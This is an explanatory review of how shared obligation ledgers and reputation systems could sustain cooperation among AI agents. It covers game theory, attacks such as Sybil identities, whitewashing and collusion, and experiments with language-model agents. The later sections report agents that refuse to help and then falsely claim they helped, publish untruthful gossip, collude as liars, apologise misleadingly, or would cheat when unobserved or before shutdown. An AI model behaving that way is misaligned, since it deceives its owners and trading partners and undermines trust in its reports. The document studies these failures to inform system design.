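# Obligation Ledgers and Reputation Systems for Cooperation Among AI Agents

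## What obligation ledgers and reputation systems are for

An obligation ledger is a shared record of the services or money that participants owe one another. A reputation system collects reports of past conduct and puts them in a form others can act on, such as a score or a list of finished jobs. People already use both, in the form of shopkeepers' tabs and credit bureaus. Both could also support trade among AI agents. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that takes actions for an owner, such as buying or selling services. The owner is the person or organisation that controls the agent and gains or loses from what it does.

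Suppose agents A, B and C have different owners. A translates documents, B runs computations and C searches data. On Monday B needs a translation from A, on Wednesday A needs a search from C, and on Friday C needs a computation from B. All three owners benefit if all three jobs get done, but no two agents need each other's services at the same time, so no pair can swap. Such specialisation is plausible. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe one agent coordinating a financial report while others find the filings, extract the figures and run the analysis, and they expect cheap specialists to undercut general-purpose systems on narrow tasks.

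Two things can go wrong in the week of A, B and C. First, A works on Monday and gets nothing until Wednesday, when it receives help from an agent it has never helped, so someone has to keep track of what A is due. Second, the agents are strangers, and B may not turn up on Friday once it has its translation.

A ledger deals with the first problem by counting. Suppose the three services are worth one unit each:

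| After | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday: A translates for B | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wednesday: C searches for A | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Friday: B computes for C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A record of conduct could lead to the same exchanges that week without any counting. On Wednesday, C looks A up, finds that A delivered on Monday, and helps. B helps on Friday because a refusal would go on B's record and B would lose its next translation.

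Each record can partly replace the other. A positive balance is evidence of good conduct, since the agent has given more than it has received. A good reputation can replace upfront payment. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents pledge their reputation as collateral for debts, with damage to that reputation as the penalty for failing to honour a recorded obligation. But a balance of zero may belong to a newcomer or to an agent that has repaid ten thousand jobs, and it does not show whether the translations were any good. C also cannot tell from B's high score that B already owes work to forty others.

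### Money as a crude record

The three agents could use a coin to pay for favours. B would hand it to A on Monday, A would hand it to C on Wednesday, and C would hand it back to B on Friday. The coin would end the week where it started, after three favours. Its only use would be to show C that A had done something for somebody. If C could look that up, the agents wouldn't need the coin.

Kocherlakota (1996, published 1998) proved this idea formally in *Money is Memory*. In the paper's model, nobody can commit to future actions. Money is an object in fixed supply that nobody consumes or uses in production. Memory is each person's knowledge of the full histories of everyone they have had contact with, directly or indirectly. With memory, people can sustain every pattern of trade that they can sustain with money, and sometimes patterns that they can't. This makes money a primitive form of memory.

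Dentler's (2026) lecture notes, *Money Is Memory*, which borrow the title, spell out the proof for traders much like A, B and C. The traders come in three types arranged in a circle, each type supplying what another wants, and they meet at random in pairs. Half of them start with one coin each. The coins are then replaced with labels that everyone can see, "good" for traders who held a coin and "bad" for the rest. When a "bad" trader can supply what a "good" one wants, the "bad" trader supplies it and the two swap labels. A trader can now get exactly as much with a "good" label as with a coin, so anyone willing to work for the coin is willing to work for the label.

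A full history supports more trade than that. Let ε be the cost of supplying a service, u the benefit of receiving one, and β, between 0 and 1, the weight a trader puts on the next round relative to this one. Coins keep trade going if

β ≥ 6ε / (u + 5ε).

With a full history, traders can adopt a stricter rule: supply anyone who wants your service, every time, or receive nothing ever again. That rule holds up if

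β ≥ 3ε / (u + 2ε).

For u = 1 and ε = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6 with coins and about 0.43 with a full history, so a full history lets less patient traders cooperate. The thresholds differ because a sale for coins needs a buyer who has a coin and a seller who has none, while under the stricter rule every useful meeting ends in a service. Some of the gap arises only because Dentler's model limits traders to one coin each, while real traders can hold many.

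### What "complete" and "public" assume

Kocherlakota's traders know what each person could have done as well as what each person did. *Money versus Memory II* (Araujo and Camargo, 2009) considers these two kinds of information separately. If the record covers both actions and opportunities, sufficiently patient traders can achieve the best possible pattern of trade even when the record reaches only into the recent past. If the record leaves out opportunities, this result no longer holds, and money can do better than the record, because nobody can tell a trader who refused to help from one who had no chance to. For example, if A's record shows no translations for a week, C cannot know whether A turned work away or received no requests.

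A public record is one that traders can see in time to act on it. *Optimal Allocations With Incomplete Record-Keeping and No Commitment* (Kocherlakota and Wallace, 1996) models a record of everyone's actions that updates in each period with probability p, so the average wait is 1/p periods. Money has no role when p = 1, credit is impossible when p = 0, and the best arrangement in between generally uses both. Delay should matter more for software than for people, because an agent that makes ten trades a second can default 600 times before a ledger that updates once a minute shows the first default.

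How much of traders' histories must be public is less settled than the original theorem might suggest. *Limited memory and the essentiality of money* shows that a social norm can sustain ideal trade even when only a small fraction of the population has a public history. Awaya and Fukai (2016), in *A Note on "Money Is Memory"*, found a counterexample to the theorem in which traders lack some information about one another and money works better than memory because it reveals less. The basic theory also assumes that the entries are true and that each person has one history, which they cannot abandon.

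People may also fail to use a record the way the theory allows. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020), in *Money is more than memory*, put students in anonymous groups of eight, where they took turns being able to help a randomly chosen partner. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 6 points and raised the partner's from 4 to 20. Some groups had worthless tokens to pass around, some had automatic balances that rose with help given and fell with help received, and some had neither. By the fifth and last game, participants helped in 72% of encounters with tokens, 60% with balances and 47% with neither. Among people who had taken part before, the figures were 95%, 55% and 29%.

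The researchers trace the difference to debt limits. A participant with no tokens usually got no help, but balances had no lower limit, so free riders kept getting help as their balances fell. When the researchers let participants create tokens at will, cooperation dropped below the level with balances. Participants saw only whether a partner's balance was above zero, which is far less than a full history, so these results don't refute Kocherlakota. They bear more directly on obligation ledgers, where a stranger may see only a balance. Such a ledger seems to need credit lines, which are limits on how much one participant will let another owe it.

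### Three ways to trade, and what an intermediary does

B can pay A before the translation. B then risks A delivering nothing, and B must have money before it has earned any.

If B can pay later, the risk moves to A. A ledger makes the debt visible but doesn't make B pay it. Dentler makes this point about bonds, where a promise on paper needs either a borrower who can bind itself or an outsider who can force payment. Traders can withhold future services from a defaulter without outside help, but this threatens only agents that want those services.

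Or A and B can trade through a trusted intermediary, a party such as a bank, platform or court whose honesty both must rely on. In Kocherlakota and Wallace's model an outside enforcer makes the whole problem trivial, because the enforcer can simply direct each producer to produce. Real intermediaries are weaker than that and charge for their work, which comes to five jobs:

- It identifies the parties. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, notes that a software agent cannot just appear as a counterparty in ordinary finance, where institutions check customers' identities and screen for money laundering first.
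- It keeps the records of who delivered and who paid.
- It judges disputes, for example over whether A's translation was good enough to deserve payment.
- It enforces its decisions, by withholding money, closing an account or going to court.
- It absorbs losses, as when a platform refunds C after B has vanished.

A shared record can plainly take over record-keeping. The other four are harder, and how much agents can do without an intermediary depends on how far shared records can take them over. Gong adds authorisation, meaning evidence that the owner allowed this agent to make this purchase, a requirement that matters little when people shop for themselves.

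### What changes when the parties are software

Agents already buy data and computation through automated payment protocols, so the differences between them and human traders have practical weight.

AI agents are easy to copy. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that AI systems can copy, split, merge and vanish, and that a "single" agent is often several instances running on more than one model. If the owner of agent A starts fifty copies of it, it is unclear whether they share A's good record or its debts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that an agent can create other agents without registering them or recording the legal authority under which each one acts. Copying is also useful, because one copy's conduct is some evidence of how an identical copy will behave.

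AI agents act so fast that an owner who reviews their purchases at the end of the day may find thousands. A flaw that would lead a human trader to make one bad deal can lead an agent to repeat it until somebody notices.

An agent's owner can give it a new model or rewrite its instructions, and a careful translator can become careless overnight while keeping its name and score. An agent can also miss a change. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, gives the hypothetical case of a buying agent whose owner cuts its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit.

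Nobody can sue an AI agent because, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out, there is no legal entity behind the program to hold liable. The owner may well be liable, but that helps someone the agent has cheated only if they can find the owner. Arbel and colleagues call tying each action to a human "thin" identification and compare it to the customer checks that banks run. They propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people, that could hold property and be sued in its own name. If an agent has no verified owner, losing its reputation may be the main penalty for cheating, according to *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), and that penalty shrinks if the agent can easily get a new identity.

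### Terms for the technology and the attacks

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, without a central authority. Anyone can read a public blockchain, and altering old entries is very difficult. Some developers already keep reviews of agents on blockchains, using a standard called ERC-8004.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds or records and runs as written. It can release B's payment once a stated condition is met, but it cannot assess whether a translation is any good, so someone has to judge that.

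Sybil identities are many identities that one party secretly controls. B's owner could register a hundred agents and have ninety-nine of them praise the hundredth. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. That averages roughly 88 agents per person, which is not fraud in itself but shows that the number of agents is a poor measure of how many people are behind them.

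Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. For example, B takes the translation on Monday, doesn't do what it owes on Friday, and returns the following week as agent D, with no debts or history.

Collusion is coordination among participants to gain at the expense of others. A and B might praise each other for jobs that neither did, or agree to damage C's reputation. Checking identities does not expose this collusion, because A and B really have different owners. Honest reporters can also distort a record. Reid and colleagues warn that language models tend to give praise more weight than criticism when they pass on or summarise what others have said. A reputation system for agents therefore has to withstand Sybil identities and reward negative reports. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues knew of no deployed system that did either.

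## How a record of past conduct can sustain cooperation

Even if every entry is true and no agent can abandon its identity, C does not have to help A on Wednesday. The search uses some of C's resources, and C has a reason to help only if other agents will treat it better afterwards. Indirect reciprocity means helping agents because they have helped others, and biologists and economists have worked out in some detail when self-interested agents will continue to do this.

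### The donation game

Much of this work uses the donation game. Agents meet in pairs, one as donor and the other as recipient. If the donor helps, it loses c and the recipient gains b. If it refuses (defects), neither gains or loses anything. Because b is larger than c, everyone does better if everyone helps. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which agents swap roles every round and never meet the same partner twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor.

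The discount factor γ measures patience, as β did in Dentler's model, and can also represent the chance of another round. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Threats count only if agents would carry them out.

### Without a public record

If everyone knows that round 100 is the last, donors in that round have no use for a good reputation and refuse to give. Donors in round 99 then know that they will get nothing in round 100 whatever they do, so they refuse too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, even if the public record is perfect. This argument holds only if all agents share the same last round. If one owner plans to switch off one agent on Friday, the others can keep cooperating, and only that agent's last job is at risk.

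Suppose instead that the game goes on indefinitely, but only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. Refusing saves the donor c, and because no later partner will know about it, the donor's future is the same either way. Refusing is therefore always better, and Zhu and colleagues prove that universal defection is the only equilibrium.

Their result depends on an endless supply of new partners. In a closed community, a cheated agent can cheat its next partner, who cheats the next, until the agent who started it is cheated too. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) reviews this research. Kandori showed in 1992 that the threat of such contagion can keep everyone cooperating, even if agents cannot recognise one another and know only what has happened to them. Ellison showed in 1994 that agents can make the threat credible and limit the damage from an occasional mistake,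 for example by restarting cooperation from time to time. Both studied the prisoner's dilemma, which is like a donation game in which both partners choose at the same time whether to help.

Contagion spreads quickly, in a time that grows roughly with the logarithm of the population, so it takes only about twice as long to reach a million agents as a thousand. But it works badly when some agents always defect. Wolitzky reports that if each agent has even a small fixed chance of always defecting, average payoffs in a large enough anonymous population fall close to those of universal defection, however patient the agents are. One more defector barely changes how much defection there is, so no agent has much reason to avoid defecting. Recognising partners doesn't help if agents rarely meet the same one again. Cooperation becomes possible again if partners can tell each other about everyone else's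 standing, which is a reputation system spread by word of mouth. A large population of agents will surely include some that are broken or hostile, so contagion looks like a poor substitute for records.

### With a public record

In a simple model, everyone sees every action, and agents help recipients with clean records and refuse all others. An agent permanently loses its clean record if it refuses a recipient who has one.

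A donor that helps now and keeps to the rule pays c, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. Its total payoff, with later rounds discounted, is

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

A donor that refuses gets zero now and zero in every later round. Helping is at least as good if γb ≥ c, which gives the condition

γ ≥ c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 3, agents will cooperate if they value the next round at least a third as much as this one.

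Real records miss things. Let a defection reach the record only with probability q, and suppose for the moment that helpers never get a bad entry. An agent that enters the next round as a recipient with a clean record can expect

V = b − γc + γ²b − … = (b − γc) / (1 − γ²).

Helping now is worth −c + γV. Refusing is worth (1 − q)γV, because the agent keeps its future only if the defection goes unrecorded. So agents help if

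c ≤ qγV = qγ(b − γc) / (1 − γ²).

When q = 1, this reduces to γ ≥ c/b. With c = 1, b = 3 and γ = 0.9, γV is about 9.9, so a detection rate of about 10% is enough. The required rate falls to about 1% at γ = 0.99 and rises to 60% at γ = 0.5. Records can therefore miss most defections and still deter cheating, provided that agents expect to trade for a long time and would lose all of that trade after one recorded defection.

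The same arithmetic limits how far others can trust a good record. An agent with 9.9 units of future trade to lose will cheat on a job that costs it 12 units to complete, even if it has never cheated before and is certain to be caught.

### When honest agents get bad entries

Permanent exclusion is much less attractive once records contain mistakes. Suppose that with probability e the record shows a refusal when the agent in fact helped. If newcomers replace the agents that drop out, the condition becomes

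c ≤ (q − e)γ(b − γc) / (1 − γ²(1 − e)).

False entries weaken the incentive to help in two ways. Helping no longer guarantees a clean record, which is why q − e replaces q. A clean record is also worth less, because the agent will probably lose it anyway. In the example above, an error rate of 5% raises the necessary detection rate from 10% to about 17%. It also removes half of all perfectly honest agents from the market within 14 turns as donor, which takes about a minute for software that trades every few seconds.

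One way to handle errors is to tolerate a few bad entries. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies a rule under which an agent stays in good standing until its record shows K defections. If K is too low, errors alone put nearly all long-lived agents in bad standing. If K is too high, an agent with a clean record can cheat freely until it gets near the limit. Another way is to restore agents to good standing after a fixed number of rounds of punishment, as in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021). When lives are long and errors rare, this number can be large enough to deter cheating and small enough to keep most agents in good standing.

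### What the record must contain

Unlike the rule above, simpler records treat a refusal the same way no matter who asked for help. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave each player a score that starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when it refuses. Each player helps only recipients whose scores reach a threshold, which varies between players. In one simulation of 100 players, in which those who did better left more offspring, every player had a threshold of zero after 166 generations, meaning that they helped anyone whose score was not negative.

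This cooperation did not last once the simulation included occasional mutations. Players who helped everybody spread by chance among the discriminating players, and defectors then exploited their generosity. Eventually, discriminating players drove the defectors out again.

Nowak and Sigmund also found that cooperation requires the chance of knowing a recipient's score to exceed c/b, which is one third for c = 1 and b = 3. This threshold is far above the 10% in the earlier example because each donor in their model separately knows or doesn't know the recipient's score, so a defector keeps getting help from donors who don't know it. With a shared record and permanent exclusion, all future donors refuse to help a defector after a single recorded defection.

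Image scoring has a serious flaw because it discourages donors from punishing defectors. A donor that refuses to help a known defector lowers its own score, just as if it had refused an honest agent, while a donor that helps raises its score. A donor that cares about its score should therefore help the defector, and if all donors do this, defectors go unpunished. As Clark and colleagues put it in 2019, a donor will help some recipients and refuse others only if it is indifferent between helping and refusing.

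Zhu and colleagues also study a version of the donation game in which only the two parties see the donor's action, and the recipient announces it to everyone. In their proposed equilibrium, recipients announce every refusal as a defection, and donors refuse to help anyone marked by such an announcement. This is flawed because a donor that refuses a marked recipient gets marked too, so it would do better to help. The threshold γ ≥ c/b still holds if agents ignore refusals to marked recipients and few agents are marked. Even then, recipients have no positive reason to tell the truth, since their announcements do not affect their own payoffs.

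The standing rule fixes the flaw by excusing refusals to agents in bad standing. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched more widely and in 2004 identified eight norms that can maintain cooperation, now known as the "leading eight". Each norm combines a rule for judging donors with a rule for deciding whom to help. Under all eight, a donor is judged good for helping a good recipient and bad for refusing one, and a good donor can refuse a bad recipient without penalty. The norms differ in whether a donor is judged good or bad in three cases: when a good donor helps a bad recipient, when a bad donor helps a bad recipient, and when a bad donor refuses a bad recipient. Two possible verdicts in each case make eight norms.

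Simple standing and stern judging are both among the eight. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that stern judging emerged from a simulation of competing groups. The table compares the two with image scoring, simplified to two grades:

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good |
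| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

An observer applying either of the leading-eight norms in the table needs to know the donor's action and the recipient's status at the time. That status depends on how the recipient treated its earlier partners and on their status then, which depends on still earlier interactions. Clark and colleagues argue that many societies cannot supply this much information. A ledger that stores everyone's current status makes the norms much easier to apply, because each update needs only the latest action and the status of the two agents involved.

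Agents must also work out which norm others are using. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) placed a single learning agent in populations that followed either the simple standing or the stern judging norm. Several standard training methods produced agents that treated every recipient alike. The researchers' method, which traces how each action affects later rewards through other agents' opinions, reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation.

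### When observers disagree

The leading eight work well if everyone agrees on who is good. If each agent keeps its own list, one misreading can damage several reputations even when everyone applies the same norm correctly. Suppose all the agents use stern judging, and A misreads one of B's jobs and concludes that B is bad. A refuses B and considers this justified. C thinks well of B, so C marks A as bad for refusing a good agent. When C later refuses A, agents who still think well of A mark C as bad.

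Hilbe and colleagues drew attention to the problem of disagreements about reputations in 2018, and Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) describe how these can make cooperation break down in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* reports that eight norms recover from a single disagreement at different speeds. *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations* reports high and stable cooperation among people who follow their own or their friends' opinions and cooperate even when those opinions differ.

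A shared ledger removes this kind of disagreement if it records one verdict on each agent, though any mistake in that verdict then misleads everyone who relies on it. If the ledger records only events and its readers judge them, agents with different norms, or different views of whether a translation was good, will disagree again.

### How little a record can contain

Clark and colleagues (2021) study how little information is enough to sustain cooperation in a very large population where both partners choose at the same time. They look for strict equilibria, in which any agent that deviated would be worse off. This rules out cooperation that depends on agents being indifferent between cooperating and defecting, as it does under image scoring.

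If a record covers only an agent's own actions, refusing a defector hurts the agent's record as much as refusing an honest partner. When partners exchange gifts, each giving up c so that the other gains b, refusing also saves the same c in both cases. An agent willing to refuse one partner is therefore willing to refuse the other, so nobody singles out defectors and a bad record has no consequences. Clark and colleagues prove that universal defection is then the only strict equilibrium.

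Also recording what partners did to the agent is enough to fix this. The record then shows whether an agent refused a partner who was helping it or one who was refusing it, and only refusing a helper counts as misconduct. If agents live long and make few errors, nearly all of them can cooperate. In the one-sided donation game, the recipient doesn't act, so the record has to include the recipient's status instead.

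Records of an agent's own actions can be enough to sustain cooperation in some kinds of joint work. Suppose the payoff is 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. Let g be the extra gain from defecting on a partner who cooperates, and l the loss from cooperating with a partner who defects. In gift exchange, g = l. But if two agents each write half of a program, and each half is worth much less alone, l is larger than g because an agent that does its half gets little for its work when its partner shirks. The 2019 rule that tolerates a limited number of defections works if g < l/(1 + l). For g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, it can keep at most about 71% of agents cooperating as lives become long and errors rare.

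Agents that trade can usually also decline a deal. Clark and colleagues show that if walking away gives both sides something, but less than cooperating would, records of an agent's own actions can again support cooperation. An agent gains nothing by walking away from a partner it expects to cooperate, so the record can ignore walking away. A market's reputation system can therefore record broken agreements and leave out refusals to deal, so that no agent loses standing for avoiding a cheat.

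A record may fail to sustain cooperation if agents can leave out the agreements they broke. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) studies agents that can erase new entries about themselves, as when a restaurant pays a customer to withdraw a bad review. Such an agent can always keep the record it already has, so others can reward it but never punish it. Once a better record would no longer benefit the agent, it has no reason to cooperate. Pei proves that sufficiently long-lived agents will almost never cooperate, even if they are very patient, whereas without erasure a long future gives agents a reason to cooperate.

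### Other equilibria

Universal defection remains an equilibrium in all of these models. If no donor looks at records, a clean record brings no benefit, so agents have no reason to maintain one by cooperating. A good record system makes cooperation possible, but agents still have to expect one another to use it.

The records agents start with can also affect how much a community cooperates. In one example from Clark and colleagues' 2019 paper, agents have an 80% chance of surviving each round, 2% of cooperative acts are recorded as defections, and agents stay in good standing until their second recorded defection. The community can settle at three different levels of cooperation. It moves to the highest if enough agents start with good records and to the lowest if too many start with bad ones.

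The theory also is not specific to helpful conduct. The 2021 result on records of both partners' actions covers any shared conduct that leaves each participant better off than it would be if the others did their worst to it. This holds even if outsiders lose, so the same kind of record can sustain a cartel in which sellers shun anyone who undercuts an agreed price.

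## Whether language-model agents respond to reputation

Game theory assumes that agents weigh what they save by cheating now against the trade they would lose later. Language models may not behave this way, because they learn mostly from human text and their developers then train them to be helpful. An agent might help everyone regardless of their record, refuse everyone, or misread the record. Researchers have begun to test this by having language models play donation games and similar ones with each other.

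### Early experiments

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether groups of agents could develop indirect reciprocity on their own. Twelve agents running the same model each started with 10 units, and recipients got twice what donors gave. Each donor saw how much its recipient had last given and to whom, then the same information about that earlier recipient's previous donation, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs per model.

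Claude 3.5 Sonnet built up cooperation in three of its five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash made small gains, and GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in every run. Claude's success may have depended on the first generation's generosity. That generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources in the three successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. When donors saw only the recipient's previous decision, Claude's gains shrank and Gemini's disappeared. This fits the theory that donors need to know both that a recipient refused to give and whom it refused.

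These models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But they show that two models can reach very different outcomes when given the same game and the same record.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepuNet, a reputation system. After each meeting, an agent writes an opinion of its partner, scores the partner from −1 to 1, and decides whether to stay linked to it. It can also pass its opinion on to another agent, which judges how credible the gossip is.

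Twenty agents played three games: a prisoner's dilemma, a choice about joining an energy-saving scheme, and an investment game in which one side could break an agreed split. Each game ran until cooperation levelled off. When the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, cooperation at the end averaged 93%, 85% and 98% in the three games with RepuNet, and 9%, 19% and 17% without it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, ten of the twenty agents were instructed to be altruistic and cooperative. Those instructions can't explain the whole result, because the same ten agents were present when cooperation collapsed. But the experiment doesn't show whether reputation would work if all the agents were self-interested.

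It also provides little evidence about cooperation between strangers. When Ren and colleagues removed gossip but kept the rest of RepuNet, cooperation was still 90%, 81% and 96%. The agents evidently relied mainly on their own dealings with one another, which is feasible in a group of twenty but not in a large market.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu and colleagues ran a stricter test with a system called ALIGN. They instructed every agent to maximise only its own long-run payoff, and no pair met twice. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so a game lasted 36 rounds and each agent was the donor about four times. A donor that helped gave up 1 unit, and the recipient gained 5.

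After each round, the recipient published a message about the donor in one of five tones: praise, neutral comment, mockery, complaint or criticism. The messages did not have to be truthful, and later donors could read all of them.

The researchers tested eight models, with five runs for each. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0. They called four of them chat models and the other four reasoning models, meaning those with stronger step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which donors helped. Agents believed the game would go on indefinitely, except in the "known last round" column. The discount factor γ was 0.99 except in the last column.

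| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Chat models* | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 24 |
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 1 |
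| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 0 | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 | 4 |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models. The averages for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen are rough, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points, because results varied widely between runs.

The last two columns show whether agents cooperate only when it is in their interest. Self-interested agents should not cooperate when everyone knows which round is last, and six of the eight models almost never helped in that case. They should also not cooperate at γ = 0.1, below the threshold c/b of 0.2. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini fit this prediction almost perfectly. At γ = 0.5, above the threshold, they cooperated 80% and 97% of the time. GPT-4o Mini helped in nearly every round with gossip, whether or not it was in its interest.

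DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini were also the steadiest when the researchers changed the set-up. Without the standard prompt's advice on how to find an equilibrium, both models cooperated 100% of the time, while Kimi fell from 73% to 46%, LLaMA fell from 94% to 58%, and Gemini rose from 60% to 91%. In a prisoner's dilemma with gossip and five agents, DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini still cooperated at least 95% of the time, but LLaMA cooperated only 17% of the time. For the less steady models, a cooperation rate from one set-up is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another.

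The researchers also set up a market with six sellers and six buyers, which is closer to trade in services. Sellers could save money by supplying low quality, and buyers could post reviews. With reviews, DeepSeek Reasoner's sellers supplied high quality 99% of the time, up from 11% without them, and its buyers chose the more expensive customised product 95% of the time, up from 8%. o4-mini's sellers supplied high quality about 82% of the time even without reviews. GPT-4o Mini was very generous in the donation game but supplied high quality only 13% of the time with reviews, so generosity in one game is evidently a poor guide to honesty in another.

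### Free riders or followers of incentives

Piedrahita and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models became free riders in public goods games, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each player does better by not contributing. Some researchers have concluded that reasoning makes models selfish, but Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models follow incentives and cooperate only when it benefits them.

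Both readings predict that an agent will defect when nobody will learn what it did. They differ when an agent would gain more from a good reputation than it gives up to earn one, because a free rider would still defect, while an agent that follows incentives would cooperate.

The most direct evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3.1, which the researchers ran with and without its thinking mode. At γ = 0.1, where helping isn't worthwhile, thinking lowered cooperation from 27% to 0%. Where reputation made cooperation worthwhile, thinking mostly raised it, from 94% to 100% in the donation game, from 68% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, and from 71% to 99% for high-quality sales. The exception was the donation game at γ = 0.5, where cooperation was 90% without thinking and 80% with it.

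This favours the incentive reading for DeepSeek, and o4-mini's results also favour it. The evidence is weaker for Kimi, which cooperated 52% of the time at γ = 0.1. The agents had explicit instructions to be self-interested and rational, so the experiments show how well models follow those instructions, not what they would do without them.

Reputation systems are designed for agents that follow incentives closely. Such an agent will also cheat on its last job before its owner shuts it down, or whenever it works out that nobody will report it. GPT-4o Mini helps indiscriminately, so it needs less policing but is easy to exploit.

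### What a report must convey

Free text conveys more information than a verdict. Zhu and colleagues tested how much this matters by letting recipients publish only a 1 or a 0. When the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20% and Kimi's from 73% to 3%. One o4-mini donor refused to donate, reasoning that signals without a fixed meaning could not bring it future help.

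Telling all the agents that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning restored o4-mini to 99%. Kimi recovered only to 56%, and Qwen reached 36%, compared with 69% with free text. The strongest models therefore mainly needed the scores to have a shared meaning, which a registry can supply by defining them. Weaker models seem to need the free-text explanation as well.

Language models already know from their training that praise is good and criticism is bad. The learning agent built by Lin and colleagues had no such head start and no language model. It could give any amount between nothing and a full donation, and it had to discover what signals between 0 and 1 meant to the agents around it. A small change in its behaviour alters its payoff by

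−c × (change in what it gives) + b × (change in what others give it).

The second part is hard to learn because it depends on how other agents respond. Giving more today changes the recipient's signal, which changes the learner's reputation, which changes what later donors give. To predict these effects, the learner fits a model of how every other agent acts and judges, using only public observations.

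The learner did as well with these fitted models as with access to the other agents' actual rules. But because the other agents never changed their rules, the experiment shows only that an agent can learn to fit into a working reputation system, not that a group of learners could create one.

### False reports

Some models in the ALIGN experiments published false reports without being told to lie. One Gemini recipient praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and a Qwen recipient condemned a donor that had helped. Chat models tended to describe refusals neutrally, whereas reasoning models usually criticised them. In Ren and colleagues' energy-saving game, about 90% of gossip was positive. A system that counts complaints may therefore miss bad conduct that agents witnessed but described politely.

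Zhu and colleagues also added two colluding liars, which always refused to help, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, ordinary agents still earned more on average than the liars. The ordinary agents compared the messages with their own experience, discounted the false accusations and helped the liars less. This is encouraging, but earning more than the liars is a weak test, because honest agents can earn more than their attackers and still be much worse off than before the attack. The experiment also had only two liars, whereas one owner could register hundreds of identities.

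Letting donors publish accounts of their own behaviour did more visible damage. Although recipients could still contradict them, cooperation fell from 94% to 15% with LLaMA, from 73% to 22% with Kimi and from 69% to 0% with Qwen. Donors running these models often refused to help and then claimed they had. One Qwen donor reasoned that other agents would not know whom to believe when the two accounts conflicted. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini remained almost entirely honest and cooperated at least 94% of the time. Most online marketplaces let sellers describe themselves, so it would be wise for an agent registry to keep sellers' claims separate from customers' reports.

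### Apologies and compensation

An agent that has defaulted may try to repair the relationship. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano et al., 2026) tested this with much newer models. Two agents running the same model received the outcome of a supposed previous round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each decided whether to apologise, saw what the other had decided, and then chose whether to cooperate.

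The table shows how often the defector and its partner each cooperated next, after one agent had defected against a cooperating partner and then apologised.

| Model | Agent that apologised | Its partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini reliably cooperated after apologising, but their partners often defected anyway. Claude's apologies were also informative, since it cooperated only 41% of the time when it did not apologise. Mistral's apologies could be misleading. After both agents had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time when it apologised and 94% when it didn't. It also routinely apologised after its partner had cheated it. In all 30 of those trials without any earlier history, both agents apologised and then defected.

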